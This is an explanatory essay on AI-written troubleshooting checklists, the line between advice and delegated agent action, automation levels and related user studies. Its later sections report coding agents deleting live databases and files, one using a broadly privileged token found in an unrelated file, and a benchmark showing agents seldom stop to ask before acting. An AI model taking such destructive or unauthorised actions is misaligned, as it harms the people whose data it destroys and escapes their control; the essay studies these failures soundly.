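# Using AI-generated checklists as decision aids while a human makes the decisions

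## What a checklist is, and what changes when an AI writes it

A checklist is a list of items to do or check, which people use so they don't have to rely on memory alone. Pilots read one before take-off, surgical teams read one before the first incision, and system administrators keep them for updates and backups. People normally write checklists in advance, for recurring tasks. An AI assistant, meaning an AI system that answers in text and changes nothing outside the conversation, can write one in seconds for a fault that has occurred once, on one machine. The person who asked then decides which items to carry out.

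Take a small office whose website has stopped answering after an update to the server, the computer that holds the site. The employee who looks after it is not a specialist. She describes the fault to an assistant and gets back three possible causes, each with a test:

1. The web service, the program that answers requests from browsers, is not running. Test: ask the server for the status of that service.
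2. The certificate, a file that lets browsers confirm that they have reached the right site, has expired. Test: read the expiry date in the file.
3. A firewall rule, part of the filter that decides which network traffic gets in, blocks visitors. Test: request the home page from the server itself and then from another computer. If only the server gets an answer, suspect the firewall.

This is a troubleshooting checklist: a list of possible causes of a fault, with a test for each.

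### Routine lists, fault lists and scripts

People use the word "checklist" for different kinds of list. A routine list is for confirming steps that its reader already knows how to do. In the office, the employee would go through one at every update: take a backup, note the old version number, install the update, then load the home page. She uses it when nothing is wrong, and she should complete every item.

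A troubleshooting checklist starts from a problem, and the person using it will probably not need every item. If the web service has stopped, for example, checking the certificate can wait. Each result changes what is worth doing next, so these lists are often flow charts. *Checking all the boxes* (Alfred, Barg-Walkow and colleagues, 2024), a review of checklist design for hospitals, treats diagnostic lists as distinct from fixed sequences, loose inventories, lists that staff repeat during a process, and criteria for judging quality. Airlines similarly give crews a normal checklist for each phase of flight and separate lists for abnormal situations and emergencies.

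A script is a file of commands that a computer runs in order. It can contain the same steps as a checklist, but nobody reads them as they run. The author made the decisions beforehand, and nothing checks the result of one command before the next one starts unless the author programmed a check. Suppose the firewall was at fault, and the employee runs a script that restarts the web service, renews the certificate and opens the firewall. The site comes back, but she does not know which of the three changes fixed it, and she may have opened something that a colleague had closed for a reason.

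The best-known evidence on checklists concerns routine lists, which limits how much of it carries over to the office.

### Reading and doing, or doing and confirming

Much of what researchers know about how people use checklists comes from airline cockpits. *Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993) reported on 42 crews at one large US airline. Observers watched them from a spare cockpit seat over 72 flights and about 140 hours. The crews did not know the specific purpose of the observations, and the observers took no notes in flight.

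Degani and Wiener distinguish two ways of using a checklist. With a do-list, the crew reads each item and does it before moving on to the next. With challenge-response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, then one reads out each item while the other checks it and answers. Alfred and colleagues call much the same methods "read–do" and "do–confirm". Most commercial crews used challenge-response. Its advantage is that the crew covers each item twice, so if a pilot forgets to set the flaps, they should notice when they go through the list. A do-list has no second check, so an item that the crew skips after an interruption can easily go unnoticed.

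This second chance depends on the crew reading the card and checking the switches. At night, some pilots took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card and went through the items from memory. Often the pilot flying gave the correct answer as soon as he heard the item, without checking the switch. Delta Flight 1141 crashed after taking off without flaps, although the crew had made the proper calls. Investigators measured less than a second between the challenge "flaps" and the reply. These were paper lists; electronic checklists have misled crews in other ways. Degani and Wiener did not set out to estimate rates, so their observations show that crews do these things, but not how often.

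The employee in the office has to read each item and then do it. She cannot use the list to confirm a set-up of her own, because she did not know what to check before it arrived. Only the tests give her a second look, if she runs them and reads the results before she changes anything.

### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

The famous story of how aviation got its checklist is mostly accurate. On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on take-off at Wright Field, Ohio, with what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls a very experienced crew. The board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, ruled out structural and engine failure. The rudder and the elevator, the surfaces that turn the nose sideways and up or down, were still locked. According to a survivor's account in the Air Force Historical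 Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, a piece of wood with a red streamer held these surfaces still on the ground in earlier aircraft. The Model 299 replaced this visible reminder with internal locks that the pilot released with his foot, and neither man at the controls had released them.

Schultz (2012), in *Where did checklists come from?*, credits the crash with convincing the Army Air Corps to introduce checklists. Business & Commercial Aviation (2018) describes two earlier examples, an 18-item list for the Curtiss Jenny, an early biplane, and a 1918 guide to the Bristol Fighter with headings much like modern ones. Bohn (2013), in *Not Flying by the Book*, argues that slow adoption of checklists led to many deaths in the Second World War.

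Surgery took up the idea on a large scale about seventy years after the crash. The World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a list of 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies and the count of sponges and needles. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the list. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) made the same kind of comparison across Ontario, where the health ministry had required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

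| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% (P = 0.003) | 0.71% to 0.65% (P = 0.13) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% (P < 0.001) | 3.86% to 3.82% (P = 0.29) |

P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, the eight hospitals improved a great deal, while Ontario's did not measurably improve.

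Neither study had a control group, and the eight hospitals changed their routines as well as adding a checklist. Teams had to introduce themselves and hold briefings, and three hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics before surgery. Across all eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 56% to 83%. People also tend to work better when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same result whether or not an observer was in the room, but they concede that they could not separate this effect from the others.

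The Ontario result has its own weaknesses. About 60% of the procedures were on patients who did not stay in hospital, against fewer than 10% in the WHO study, so there was less harm to prevent. A real effect on deaths also remains possible, since the data fit anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. It is also unclear whether teams really used the list, although Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubts such figures. In one Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams fully completed the list in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, since teams may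 have the least time for it in the most urgent cases. Some of the people who had helped to introduce the list across Canada also objected to the study's method and conclusions in a comment that Longwoods published.

Later work has not settled which study is right. A review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. Most plausibly, a written list does little by itself, and the gains come when people stop, talk and change how they work. Even this is uncertain, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran a special intervention or educational programme with their list. In any case, an AI assistant's list comes without a team, a briefing or an enforced pause.

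### When a checklist fits the task

Alfred and colleagues propose seven questions for deciding whether to use a checklist. Do people agree on the tasks? Are the tasks tangible, finite, repetitive, actionable and achievable? Do people commonly miss critical steps? If any answer is "no", they recommend looking for another solution, such as a forcing function, which is a design that makes the wrong action impossible. They rate a good checklist as moderately effective, stronger than a policy or an appeal to vigilance but weaker than a redesign. They based the questions on the literature, their own experience and comments from human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, but nobody had tested the questions with healthcare workers.

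The office's problem fails the test if the questions are read strictly, because its website doesn't go down often enough to make the task repetitive and nobody there has agreed on the steps. But Alfred and colleagues can hardly intend so strict a reading, since they include a diagnostic type of checklist for troubleshooting and say their guidance is mainly for non-routine tasks. Stopped services, expired certificates and blocked traffic recur across many offices, even if each office meets them only once. The individual checks are finite, and anyone with access to the server can run them.

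The question about missed steps fits this case poorly because the employee never knew she should check the firewall, so she could not have forgotten to do it. Alfred and colleagues draw on a model by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, in which the typical error changes with experience. People doing familiar work slip or forget, while people in an unfamiliar situation misread the signs and reason wrongly from them. A routine checklist mostly guards against forgetting, whereas the assistant's list supplies knowledge that its reader lacks. This is riskier. A pilot who finds an absurd flap setting on a checklist can object from experience, but the employee has little knowledge of her own with which to recognize a wrong item.

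### A list written by a language model

The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve these predictions. The model answers a question by producing a likely next piece, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. Its developers have also trained it on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. An agent is an AI system that can run commands, edit files or call other services. It may contain the same model, connected to tools that execute what the model writes. An agent with access to the office's server could run all three tests and restart the web service while the employee watched.

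Training on accurate text makes true answers more likely, often much more likely, and some assistants search the web before they answer. But the models are built to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be just as likely as a true one, and just as grammatical. The office's own list includes a small example. Apache, a widely used web service, is called "apache2" on Ubuntu and "httpd" on Red Hat's systems, which are both versions of the Linux operating system. A status command looks equally correct with either name. If the employee types the wrong one, the server replies that it can't find the service, and she could easily take that as proof of the first cause on her list.

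In exchange, she gets a list that fits her problem. A printed manual is unlikely to have a page on this symptom in her server after this update. Getting the list takes almost no effort, and she can ask for another in half a minute if none of the first three causes is the right one.

Her list has gone through none of the steps that normally come between a checklist's first draft and its use. Alfred and colleagues place their questions within a five-stage process: conception, design, testing, introduction with training, and revision until someone retires the list. The assistant's list has completed only the first two. US aviation rules, which Degani and Wiener quote, require every airline to have an approved check procedure for each type of aircraft. Nobody has approved or tested the office's list, and it has no owner or version number. Models usually sample partly at random from likely continuations,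 so a colleague who types the same question may get different causes in a different order. If the second test turns out to be useless, nobody corrects it for the next person.

The list also depends on how the employee described the fault. Whoever writes a cockpit checklist knows the aircraft, but the assistant has only her description and any error messages she pastes in. An expired certificate, for instance, normally makes the browser show a warning page. If she saw that warning but wrote "not answering", she left out her best clue. If nothing loaded at all, the certificate is the least likely of the three causes, and it is on her list because nothing in her description ruled it out.

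## Where advice ends and delegated action begins

The employee has her list of three causes, and nothing on the server has changed yet. If she wants more help, she could ask the assistant for the exact commands and paste them in herself. She could also give an agent permission to inspect the server and report back, or let it repair the site while she answers the phone. Each option saves her more work than the last, but at some point she stops deciding what happens to the server.

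Advice is AI output that has no effect until a person carries it out. A delegated action is a step that an agent carries out on a person's behalf. The difference is usually obvious. When it isn't, it helps to ask who makes the last decision before something changes, and whether that person understands what will change. An employee who makes that decision and understands its effect is taking advice. She has delegated if the software makes the decision, or if she approves a change without understanding it.

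The employee needs to understand a step only well enough to say beforehand what it should change. She doesn't have to know how a web service works, but she should be able to say, for instance, that it will stop and start again and that visitors will get nothing for a few seconds. She can then judge whether now is a good time, and she has a chance of noticing if something else happens.

A large part of the advantage of advice over delegation is that the person thinks the action through. Under a simpler definition, based only on who enters the command, a repair she has thought through would count the same as a command she pasted blindly. Anyone can observe who enters a command, though, and that definition is good enough for deciding which software gets a password to the server.

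### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers were grading the ground between the two long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were studying how people could control undersea robots from a distance. They described ten levels of automation for a decision that a person shares with a computer. In the short form that later papers usually reprint, the levels are roughly these:

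1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to tell her.
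10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The steps on this ladder that matter most here are level five, where the computer can first change something, and level six, where the person's silence starts to count as consent. At level six, she can lose the final decision by being out of the room.

A single number is too crude to describe the level of automation in a system that does several jobs. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation for each. A smoke alarm, for example, does the first two by itself and leaves the other two to the people in the building.

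The table applies both schemes to four ways the office could use AI. The last column gives the level for choosing a step and carrying it out.

| Set-up | Collects information | Works out the cause | Chooses the step | Carries it out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Employee | Assistant and employee | Employee, from suggestions | Employee | 3 or 4 |
| Agent limited to reading | Agent | Agent | Employee, from suggestions | Employee | 3 or 4 |
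| Agent that asks before each command | Agent | Agent | Agent, with her approval | Agent | 5 |
| Agent that acts freely | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | 7 to 10 |

The list of three causes is at level three. A reply giving a single command to try would have been at level four.

The read-only agent is the reason for distinguishing four functions. Its output is still advice, because the employee makes every change, even though running commands by itself sounds like a high level of automation. With a chat answer, she runs the tests and sees the results herself, but with the agent she may see only its summary of them. Reading can also expose private data, because a server's files may contain passwords or customers' addresses, and whatever the agent reads usually goes to the company that runs the model.

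An agent that asks before running a command is giving advice if the employee reads the command and can say what it will do, because she then decides as much as if she had typed it herself. If she can't, the agent has in effect decided. Many agents also let the user approve all future commands of a given kind, so the same agent may work at level five for one command and level seven for the next.

Letting an agent act freely is delegated action by any definition. The agent's level of automation, from seven to ten, depends on what it reports, and an agent that keeps a full log nobody opens is not much better than one at level eight.

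### Cases near the line

Suppose the assistant replies with one long command, and the employee pastes it into the server's command window without reading it. Although the command runs only because she pasted it, she has left the choice of what it does to the assistant. This is delegated action, even though no AI agent is involved. In one respect it is worse than using an agent, which would receive the error message if the command failed halfway and could stop there. She can turn the command back into advice by finding out what it will change before she runs it.

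A forty-line script that she runs once is harder to classify. She makes one decision, but the script may make a dozen changes before she sees a result. It may also contain conditions, such as restoring the old settings if the service fails to start, so part of the choice is settled only when it runs. The test is still whether she can say what will be different at the end. The script is advice if it only gathers status reports into one file, because she can describe that result in a sentence. If it edits the firewall, renews the certificate and restarts the web service, she probably can't, and running it is delegated action.

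A colleague who looks after servers for a living might read that second script and know exactly what it would do, so for him it would be advice. The same file can be advice for one person and delegated action for another, much as two people can sign the same contract when only one of them can read the language.

When she approves commands by habit, the agent's work becomes delegated action. Suppose an agent has asked her for permission thirty times this morning, and each command was harmless. The thirty-first deletes the settings of the old version, which she would need to undo the update, and she allows it as quickly as the others. The agent is formally at level five but is effectively working at level seven. The pilots who answered a checklist item without looking at the switch did much the same thing. The log will also be misleading, because it will show that she approved the deletion,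 and anyone who reads it later will think the decision was hers.

The last case is a diagnostic command that looks harmless but restarts a service. Certbot, a widely used program for renewing certificates, has a dry-run mode that is supposed to show what a command would change without changing it. The employee might well use it to check the second cause on her list. But the dry run also runs any commands the server's owner has set to run before and after a renewal. Some owners have set these to stop and restart the web service, which may not start again after a faulty update.

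This still counts as advice, because the employee made the decision herself and could say that she expected nothing to change. She was wrong because the advice was wrong or incomplete. If a mistaken belief were enough to turn advice into delegation, all bad advice would be delegation and the distinction would be useless. The remedy also differs. Someone who pastes commands unread needs to read them, but the employee did read this one, and she could have learned of the problem only from a source outside the conversation, such as Certbot's documentation.

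If an agent that is only supposed to read runs the same dry run, it interrupts the service without anyone having decided to. Telling the agent to use only diagnostic commands would not prevent this, so "read-only" has to describe what the agent's account on the server can do. An account without the right to restart services would prevent the interruption.

### What developers tell their models

The program around the model and the model's training both affect where an agent stops to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both use these documents in training.

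OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, uses the word "assistant" for both chatbots and agents, so much of its guidance applies to both answers and actions. OpenAI treats misunderstanding as a separate risk, as when a user writes "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files on it. To prevent this, the model should identify which actions depend on a guess about what the user wants and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI recommends guarding against plain mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine, by limiting the side effects of the model's actions, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions. The model should also take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

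A month earlier, OpenAI had added two principles for agents to the *Model Spec*, which its *Model Release Notes* summarize. An agent should stay within the actions, subgoals and costs that the user has agreed to "explicitly or implicitly". It should also minimize disruption, disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again in August 2026, but its notes on that revision mention no change to these two principles.

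A lot depends on the word "implicitly". If the employee tells an agent to get the website back up, she has surely agreed to a restart of the web service. It is less clear whether she has agreed to a new firewall rule, or to removing the update, which may have closed a security hole. A human consultant would probably call her. OpenAI wants its agents to work some of this out themselves. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that a model in an agentic setting should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

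In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Anthropic's model Claude to start from what the user is trying to achieve, interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and seek clarification where there is genuine ambiguity. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a repair done, it can say so but should still try to do it the user's way. In the office, an agent that found a certificate about to expire while restarting the web service would tell the employee and normally leave the certificate alone. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, and they warn that too much caution also has drawbacks. They expect Anthropic to write more detailed guidance for agents later.

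None of these passages requires an agent to stop before every command. They mostly require it to ask when it is unsure, which doesn't help if it has confidently misread the request. The two companies also concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Agents have deleted data that their users wanted to keep. To guarantee a stop before each change, the employee has to use the agent program's settings or permissions on the server.

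### How people draw the line themselves

People distinguish getting help from handing over the job when researchers ask them directly. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain. The participants then read three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation. The first adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

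Participants then imagined new tasks and chose which of the three advisers, if any, they would use. They turned down all three in 12% of the choices about consulting an adviser, 27% of those about letting one draft a message for review, and 38% of those about letting one act for them. Consulting and acting are the most useful to compare because both used the same six situations, such as responding to an apology and screening job candidates. The difference between them was 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 20 to 32). Drafting involved different situations, so its place in the middle is less certain.

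Participants' preference among the advisers changed as well. While they were only reading advice, they most often chose the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite option (40% of choices, compared with 31% and 29% for the other two). That preference disappeared for the new tasks. Participants may have welcomed a contrary opinion only while they could overrule it, but Park and colleagues can't show this, because in the second part nobody saw what the advisers would say about the new tasks.

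All these choices were hypothetical, and a moral dilemma is not much like a broken server. Still, in 62% of the choices about acting, participants were willing to let one of the advisers act.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates each used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work, and checking which version of an assignment to submit. The documents were invented and the emails went through a test account. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

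Trust was lowest for the email, averaging 3.10 against 3.80 to 3.95 for the four other tasks, although the difference from the planning task was not statistically significant. The wish to be asked for approval averaged 4.65 for the email, significantly higher than for every other task (2.40 to 2.85). OpenClaw had sent the message without showing it first, and all 20 students commented on that. They had no major complaint about the text itself and rated its success at 3.70. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes that it had asked. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send the email, but still thought it should have waited until someone had reviewed the message.

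The researchers had classed the assignment check as irreversible and as the task with the highest stakes, yet the wish for approval was lower there than in any other task. This is probably because the agent only named a file and left it to the student to submit it, which made its output advice by the question about the last decision, and the students treated it that way. In the planning task, by contrast, eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it, a tiny change that nobody had decided on.

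The study is small, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email differed from the assignment check in several ways at once. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students minded more that the step was irreversible or that another person would see it. They also note that the result is partly a reaction to one agent that sends without a preview. They still take the result as support for Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's view that the right amount of automation depends on the function, and the ratings fit that view well.

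If people are this wary of irreversible steps, they should hand over fewer of them when they have a choice. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, looked for this in the logged actions of 73 undergraduates, who worked through 16 tasks in a system for managing a website's posts and users. One group of 23 had only the ordinary menus, a second of 25 also had a chat assistant, and a third of 25 had the assistant and an instruction to rely on it as much as possible. The assistant could create, change and delete records, so it was really an agent.

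Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task when looking something up or deleting something, 0.35 when creating a record and 0.25 when changing one. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086) and did not follow the order of risk. Differences between individuals mattered much more than the type of operation, accounting for about half of the variation in use. Even instructing students to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly.

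This result doesn't show that people ignore risk. Dizon and colleagues call it inconclusive, because a count of messages can't distinguish a careful request from a careless one. The study included only three deletion tasks, always at the same points in the sequence. Students were following instructions to delete records in a system that existed only for the experiment, and after each successful request the screen moved to the relevant page so that they could see what had changed. An employee working on a company's only web server might hesitate more.

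Still, the log and the OpenClaw ratings may conflict less than they seem to. The student who objected to the sent email had asked for it to be sent. People may readily hand over a step and think about its consequences only after it has happened. If so, their own hesitation is a poor safeguard. Both research teams want the safeguard in the software instead. Dizon and colleagues recommend that any change an agent makes come with previews, confirmation steps and reversible operations at least as strong as those in the ordinary menus. Among the OpenClaw users, 15 of 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. A preview is more useful to the employee than a bare request for permission, which adds a click without showing her what will change.

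## The argument that advice carries less risk

A preview protects the employee only if she reads it and can tell that something is wrong. The general case for taking advice instead of delegating depends on the same thing. It has four premises:

1. A wrong suggestion does no harm until someone carries it out.
2. With advice, a person sees the suggestion before that happens.
3. That person knows things that the AI system doesn't.
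4. People work slowly enough to stop when something looks wrong.

If all four hold, a mistake in advice is less likely to do damage. All four are roughly true, but with exceptions that matter in the office.

Wrong advice can do harm without anyone carrying out a step. If the assistant tells the employee that a browser warning is nothing to worry about, she leaves an expired certificate in place. If the list omits the real cause, she may spend an hour checking the wrong ones while visitors can't load the site. Running a test can also change the system, as the dry run does when it restarts the web service.

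When an AI only advises, a person sees each suggestion before it is carried out, but how much that helps depends on what she knows. She may know that a colleague closed part of the firewall on purpose, or that the accounts program runs on the same server and must not stop before the salaries go out. The assistant doesn't have this information unless she mentions it. But she doesn't know what an unfamiliar option in a command does, so she is much better at catching a step that is wrong for her office than one that would be wrong on any server.

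Someone who types five commands can stop after reading any of the results, whereas a program can finish all five before anyone has read the first result. But working slowly helps only if the person is looking at the results, and it delays the repair when the website is down.

### What a check is worth

A simple formula gives the size of the advantage. Let p be the chance that a suggested step is wrong, and L the loss if someone carries out a wrong one. If nobody checks, the expected loss, meaning the average over many such steps, is

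pL

Now suppose a person checks each step first. This costs c, mostly her time, and she catches a wrong step in time with probability d. A wrong step gets past her with probability p(1 − d), so the expected cost is

p(1 − d)L + c

Checking therefore saves pdL and costs c. It pays when

pdL > c

The table uses hypothetical figures in euros to work through three cases, assuming one suggestion in twenty is wrong (p = 0.05).

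| Step | L | d | c | Cost unchecked | Cost checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall change, good check | 2,000 | 0.6 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| Firewall change, poor check | 2,000 | 0.1 | 15 | 100 | 105 |
| Harmless restart | 20 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 5.40 |

If checking takes five euros' worth of the employee's time and she catches six in ten wrong steps, the expected cost falls by more than half. If she takes three times as long and catches only one in ten, the expected cost is slightly higher than if she hadn't checked. Low catch rates are realistic because people often accept wrong advice.

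For the firewall change, a five-euro check only has to catch more than 5% of wrong steps to pay for itself, which is why checking is usually sensible when a lot is at stake. For the restart, the same five-euro check saves only 60 cents. With d at 0.6 and c at 5, checking pays only for steps that could cost more than about 167 euros. However, the employee has to know which steps are harmless, and even a restart may cause harm after a faulty update.

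The formula leaves out some things that could change the answer. A person who checks may also reject a correct step, which keeps the website down for longer. Averages are a poor guide when a loss could close the business. A 5% chance of losing 2,000 euros and a 0.05% chance of losing 200,000 both average 100 euros, but a small office can survive only the smaller loss. The formula also assumes that p and L are the same whether a person or an agent carries out the step, and much of the disagreement about advice and delegation is about that assumption.

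### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of the company's database to Friday, 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

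According to Crane, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into login details that didn't match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web addresses, and he says he didn't know it also gave permission to delete data. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the live database that customers depended on was gone. As far as Crane could see, its backups were gone too.

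On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the rest.

The deleted data could be recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say it took 30 minutes from when Cooper got involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails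 fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains why the recovery was possible. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the interface.

The lasting loss was far smaller than Crane's post suggests, though his customers still had a terrible weekend. He hadn't planned for the recovery, because he didn't know Railway could restore the data.

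Railway confirms that it received the request with the token, that the token had very broad rights and that there was no way to undo the deletion. Crane's account is the main source for what he had asked the agent to do, where it found the token and how it came to delete the volume. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, while conceding that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both sides had something at stake, as Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its own tools for agents. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

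The "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data. When he asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model asked for its reasons produces a plausible explanation, which may not match the process that led to the action. The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule, as Crane quotes it, covered commands for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and did not literally cover deleting storage.

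If the same model had only given advice, Crane would probably have kept his database. He hadn't asked for a deletion, and he might have wondered why a login problem required one. If he had gone ahead, he might have used Railway's dashboard, where a deleted volume stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The route the agent used had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident. Advice would have reduced L here as well as giving Crane a chance to catch the mistake.

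A bare request for permission would have protected Crane less. The question "Delete the staging volume?" rests on the same false assumption that the volume belongs only to staging, and Crane might have believed that too. He was more likely to notice that he had never wanted a deletion than to spot a technical mistake about Railway's storage.

### More deletions in July and September

Developers reported similar losses over the following months. According to the AI Incident Database's *production database servers* page, on 13 July the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data to use in tests on his own computer. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command, which emptied a table of users in the live database because the project's test settings contained that database's address. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorized deletions and said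 it was adding safeguards.

Two weeks later a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the agent ran a command from Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database as scratch space, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma warns that every run starts by wiping the shadow database without asking for confirmation. The run deleted all 22 tables, but the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

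In the September case, described in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went well. During the last, the agent cleared out an old test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 of those files, in 103 seconds according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The deletion also destroyed the local version history that could have restored them. The story is based on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

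The table lists safeguards other than human approval that would have prevented each loss or made it smaller.

| Case | How the agent reached live data | Missing safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Token with rights to the whole account | Narrow token, delayed deletion | Data restored |
| Lemos, 13 July | Live address in the test settings | Separate test database, limited account | Unknown |
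| Personal website, 28 July | Live address in the field for a disposable database | Separate test database, read-only account | Most content recovered or rebuilt |
| Coding project, September | Folder links to live files | Backup elsewhere, no right to change the originals | Unknown |

Human approval might have failed in some of these cases. On 28 July the developer would have seen a command for comparing database structures, with a long address in one of its fields. Someone who didn't recognize the address would have approved the command. Prisma describes the mistake as one wrongly pasted address turning a plan into a deletion. In September, a request to clear out an old test folder would have sounded reasonable.

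These reports can't show how often agents delete things, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. They also can't show that advice is safer in practice, because a person who loses a database by pasting a bad command from a chat is less likely to make the news than one whose agent deletes it.

### Whether agents stop to ask

The office could have an agent do the routine steps and ask the employee about the dangerous ones, but this compromise depends on how reliably the agent asks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models from five families on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

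The scenarios include 48 pairs that differ in one feature. For example, a user asks to have generated files cleaned up, and the proposed action either moves a picture to the trash or deletes it permanently. All ten models were less likely to act when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes had no effect on one model and a 65-point effect on another.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with 15 simulated tools. The models could stop to ask the user in every task, but each did so less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging a proposed action. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

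The cause of the drop is uncertain because the two tests differed in several ways. In the judging test, the model saw a proposed action and a list of options that included asking for permission. In the test with tools, it had to work out the action itself, and the task didn't mention permission. But the second test is much closer to office work, where an agent isn't given a list of options before each command. A model that gives sensible answers about when to ask for permission may not ask when it has access to a server.

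Scores for agreement with people can also be misleading. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally wrote a crude rule that chose responses by keyword. The rule matched the students' majority more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Reformatting the same question changed one model's rate of choosing to act by 52.5 percentage points.

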